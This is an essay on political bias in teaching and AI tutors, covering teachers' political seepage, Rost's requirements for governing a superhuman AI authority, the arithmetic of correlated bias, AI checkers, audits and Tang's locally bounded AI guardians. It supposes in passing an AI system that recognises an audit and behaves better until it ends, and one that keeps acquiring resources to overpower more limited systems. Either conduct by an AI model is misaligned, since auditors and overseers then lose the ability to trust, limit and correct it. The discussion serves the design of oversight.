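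According to West Side Story's *Freedom of teach*, the study covered 1,001 students in 21 Midwestern schools, and most did not change their beliefs after hearing their teachers' views. This is reassuring, but students may not realise that a teacher has influenced them. McAvoy describes an economics teacher who remarks in passing that every indicator shows the economy improved under President Obama, and that anyone who disagrees is ignorant. Whether the economy improved depends on which indicators one uses and what one compares them with, but many students would simply write down the teacher's claim.

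Hess and McAvoy call this "political seepage". They found that students in the same class often disagreed about whether their teacher had shared an opinion. Other researchers found that teachers who let such remarks slip usually didn't remember them and believed they kept their politics private. So neither the teacher nor her students can be relied on to notice seepage. A colleague with different politics who observes the class might do better.

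Other teachers keep their views to themselves. RealClearEducation's *The Case for the Political Classroom* (2021) describes one of them, Mr Kushner, whose students prepared carefully for discussions and then mostly talked to one another. Teachers in such classes supply missing information and often play devil's advocate. According to Heterodox Academy, students in these classes were much more likely than students in lecture classes to stress the importance of considering other points of view before deciding. The schools may have differed in other ways, so the discussions may not have caused this. But discussion lets classmates object to something the teacher would have let pass.

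Hess and McAvoy think teachers should decide whether to share their views based on the students' ages, the mix of opinions in the class and their own goals as teachers. An AI tutor has less information for this decision because it usually can't see who else is influencing a student. It also talks to her without classmates who might disagree with it.

### Checkers who can follow the argument

In all these cases, somebody outside the relationship knew enough to judge the educator. A history teacher can tell when another history teacher is talking nonsense. A climate scientist could assess Gore's film at least as well as Gore could. Parents may know less chemistry than the chemistry teacher, but they can ask someone who knows as much.

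Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds, which nobody needed to say because it was always true. To see what happens when it isn't, he imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over a limited area such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty. He assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, and asks whether the arrangement could meet six requirements that we normally apply to powerful institutions.

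| Requirement | What it means | Existing case he examines | His verdict on the AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can accept its right to rule | A risk score used in criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | It has to explain itself and can face penalties | Central banks | In doubt, but depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators, appointed for six months at most | In doubt, but depends on technical progress |
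| Non-domination | The governed can effectively contest its power | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but institutions might repair it |
| Resilience | Its failure doesn't bring everything else down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but institutions might repair it |

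Four requirements therefore fail because of the gap in ability itself, however people build the system. Legitimacy fails because citizens can't judge a justification they can't follow. Rost separates hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even if all of it were visible. Only the second kind makes the failure permanent. Non-domination fails because, on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. Reforming the institution, the usual remedy, would not close the gap in ability that creates this power.

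The other two failures look more like ordinary problems of institutional design. An authority that does everything better will tend to receive more and more tasks, perhaps through a series of sensible votes. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of its mandate. A country that depends on one system is in trouble if that system fails, so it could use several that check one another.

Rost's most useful point for education is that checks can fail together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still see whether it met its inflation target and replace its leaders if it didn't. But all three safeguards may depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the institution. Without that ability, they can't assess its explanations, judge its results or know when to punish it.

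This seems right, but a checker doesn't always need to know as much as the person she is checking. Someone who can't make a key can still try it in the lock, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line however brilliant its author was. Rost himself suggests limiting an AI authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes. But in education, there is no comparable test for many of the things we most want to check, such as whether a lesson on rent control was fair.

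### Advice is not government

Rost writes about power that people have to obey, which a tutor or adviser doesn't have. His example from criminal sentencing shows the difference. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. The program could inform a sentence but not determine it, and judges had to be warned about its limits.

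The failure of legitimacy mostly does not apply to advice. A government needs a justification that citizens can follow because it will enforce the decision on those who disagree. A woman who asks an AI system about pensions can ignore the answer, so the system doesn't need a right to rule her. It may still mislead her, but that is a different wrong. The case changes if her employer or bank has to follow the system's recommendation, because then she can't ignore it.

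Non-domination applies in part to advisers. An adviser can't normally interfere with anyone at will, but one who could talk people into almost anything, or who arranged most of what they saw and heard, would come close to having that power. Rost notes that judges can keep a tool in an advisory role because they can still exercise their own judgement. A judge who found that the tool was right every time she disagreed with it might reasonably stop disagreeing, and the tool would then be deciding sentences although nobody had given it that authority.

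The two repairable failures apply to AI systems almost unchanged. A user who gets good help with her taxes may ask about her job and then her marriage. Each step may be sensible, but the system's role in her private life grows the way an authority's mandate can. And if most people take advice from the same few systems, a fault in one of them affects a large part of the public at once, whether or not that system has any formal power.

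Several checks can also reduce to one with AI tutors, because parents, teachers and inspectors would all need to be able to judge the tutor. But a school can stop using a tutor it can't evaluate, which is much easier than abolishing a government.

### When everyone's teacher leans the same way

McAvoy imagines a teacher who wears a Hillary Clinton campaign badge to school in October 2016. If her colleagues wear various badges, pupils will see hers as one opinion among many. If every teacher wears the same badge, the school itself seems to have taken a side. The teacher does the same thing in both cases, so we can't judge her influence without knowing about her colleagues' influence.

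Suppose each teacher has a bias that shifts pupils' opinions one way or the other on some question. The biases average out at zero across all possible teachers, with a standard deviation of s, so about two thirds of teachers are within s of neutral. A child has n teachers who influence her equally, and ρ is the correlation between any two teachers' biases. The standard deviation of their average bias is then

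s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

| Number of teachers | Independent biases | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s | 1.00s | 1.00s |
| 3 | 0.58s | 0.68s | 0.93s |
| 30 | 0.18s | 0.48s | 0.90s |
| 1,000 | 0.03s | 0.45s | 0.89s |

With thirty independent teachers, most of the bias cancels out. Hardly any does if the teachers' biases have a correlation of 0.8, because the part they share never cancels. Thirty such teachers protect a child from bias about as well as 1.2 independent ones would, and adding another 970 makes almost no difference.

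If s is 10 points on an opinion scale and the biases follow a bell curve, the average bias of thirty independent teachers has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding 5 points in either direction. If the teachers' biases have a correlation of 0.8, the chance is about 58%.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole country. If its people learn from thousands of independent teachers, public opinion barely changes, even though many individuals pick up some bias. If they all learn from three AI models with equal shares of users, the average bias has a standard deviation of 0.58s when the models are independent and 0.93s when their correlation is 0.8. Each user may be no worse off than a pupil with one ordinary, slightly biased teacher. But if a model's bias switched one voter in a hundred from one candidate to the other, the gap between them would change by two percentage points, enough to decide a close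 election.

Koralus mentions that models trained on the same data may be very highly correlated, but he doesn't measure the correlation. In 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Those models are old now, and the questions had right answers, so the result doesn't show how far today's models lean the same way on rent control. But it suggests that we shouldn't treat models from different companies as independent.

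People who use similar models also don't automatically become more alike. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, using AI didn't make students' later essays more similar, though the students had used it for at most 35 minutes.

Human educators aren't independent of one another either. They attend the same training colleges and use the same textbooks, and China's new textbooks shifted students' opinions in the same direction across many classrooms. Torres worries that schools in liberal and conservative areas could diverge because local people tolerate bias they agree with. The national average might then stay near the middle while each town moved away from it. Somebody therefore has to check whether people in each group still hear from people outside it, as well as whether average bias is low.

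### User control and competition

One remedy is to give users more control and choice. Koralus wants people to own their AI systems, so that no company or government can change the systems without permission or cut off access to them. He also wants conversations to be private enough to protect freedom of thought, which he considers a higher standard than protecting freedom of speech. Different systems would compete in a marketplace, which would also offer "inquiry complexes", structured sets of questions that a community of truth-seekers thinks a good judgement should survive. A user could adopt one from economists and another from her church, and replace either without replacing the whole system.

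Ownership would deal with one of the worst dangers, a company quietly changing a tutor that millions of people trust. Competition would help less than it seems to. If thirty companies sell assistants built on the same model, the user still has roughly one adviser. Even with thirty separate models, if their biases had a correlation of 0.8, the average bias would be almost as large as with three. Koralus also wants systems to learn from one another and pool their inquiry complexes, which would spread good questions but could make the systems more alike.

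The swappable sets of questions may be the best part of the proposal, because two communities can disagree about what to ask even if their systems run on the same model. A tenants' union and a landlords' association would each have a user consider the questions the other preferred to avoid. But she would face both sets only if she chose both, and people often prefer advisers who agree with them.

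Privacy also makes outside checks harder, because nobody else sees a private conversation with an AI tutor, whereas a classroom has witnesses. But Koralus is right that people will censor their own thoughts if they expect someone to be listening. A user could keep her conversations private by default and share one with a friend or an independent reviewer when something seemed wrong, though this would not catch a bias she never noticed.

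### AI systems that check one another

If people can't evaluate a very capable system, perhaps another system can. Rost thinks any workable AI authority would probably need several systems with different objectives that check one another, though he doesn't test the idea.

Suppose a tutor sometimes gives misleading lessons, and each of two checkers misses 10% of them. If they miss lessons independently, both will miss only 1%. If the second also misses half of the lessons that the first one misses, 5% will get through. If they have exactly the same blind spots, 10% will get through, and the second checker will give people false confidence without catching anything the first one missed.

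Developers could measure how often two checkers miss the same faults by hiding known faults in a set of lessons and counting how many get past both. This test covers only the kinds of fault that people know how to plant, but it would still be a better guide than the number of checkers or of companies that made them. The checkers should also have different tasks, since two systems with the same task are more likely to overlook the same thing. One might look for false claims while another writes the best case for the opposing view.

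### Outside audits

An auditor can compare how an AI system responds to many different users, which no single user can do. Someone choosing a pension may be unable to tell whether the system is teaching them or misleading them with clever arguments. An auditor could send the system a thousand invented customers, half of whom would do better with the pension that pays no commission, and see what it recommended to each half. The auditor wouldn't need to be as clever as the system, because they would have set up the cases and would know the right answers.

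An audit can also reveal a bias too small for any user to notice. If a system moves each user one point closer to supporting rent control, a large enough randomised trial could detect the shift. This kind of bias matters most when millions of people use the same model.

Contested questions are harder to audit because auditors have political views of their own. Torres's experiment suggests a way to test whether those views affect their verdicts. Some auditors would read a conversation in which the system leans left, and others would read the same conversation with the lean reversed. If their verdicts depend on which side the system favours, the audit needs people from both sides and a rule for settling disagreements. Auditors could use the High Court's standard of fair and dispassionate treatment, which would not require the system to give a weak view equal time.

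A capable system might recognise an audit and behave better until it was over. Auditors could make audits harder to recognise by using anonymised real conversations from users who agreed to share them. They would also need access to every new version, and their pay shouldn't depend on the company's approval.

### Tang's local guardians

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, thinks AI systems should answer to particular communities. Tang compares them with *kami*, spirits in the Japanese Shinto tradition that may belong to one river or one forest and have no ambition to rule beyond it. An AI system for a school district would serve only that district. Local people would write its rules, define what counts as harm, and be able to change the rules or appeal against its decisions. The system would have a cap on its computing resources and a mandate that expires, and it would need new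 democratic approval to take on anything else.

These limits are close to the remedy that Rost suggests for mandates that keep growing. They also provide a check that schools already have, from people who know the learners and live with the results. Even if parents in a small town couldn't follow the tutor's reasoning, they could notice that their children had stopped arguing with it.

Tang can point to some success in Taiwan, where citizens used AI tools to discuss how to stop fraudulent ads that used faked videos of famous people. The measures they proposed had more than 85% support across party lines, and the legislature changed the law within months. This shows that ordinary people can agree on rules for technology companies. But victims of fraud eventually discover it, so the case doesn't show that people can supervise a system that understands far more than they do.

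Local control also doesn't guarantee independence. A thousand districts could each write their own rules for copies of one model, and any bias the rules didn't address would remain in every copy. Tang's plan would reduce correlated influence much more if districts also chose models with different training, which might be expensive. Communities can also be oppressive, and a sect would welcome a tutor that answered only to it. Tang replies that people belong to many overlapping communities, so no single guardian would control a whole person. That is true of most adults, but a child in a closed sect belongs to only one community and would still need an outside inspector.

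The most serious objection is that a system with strict limits may lose out to one without them. People might prefer an assistant that can help with everything, and an AI system that kept acquiring resources could overpower more limited ones. Tang accepts that this is the central difficulty, and hopes to make defence easier than attack, so that cooperation becomes the better strategy. A school district can't bring that about by itself. National governments would have to enforce the limits, and they would need to be able to tell when a system had exceeded them.
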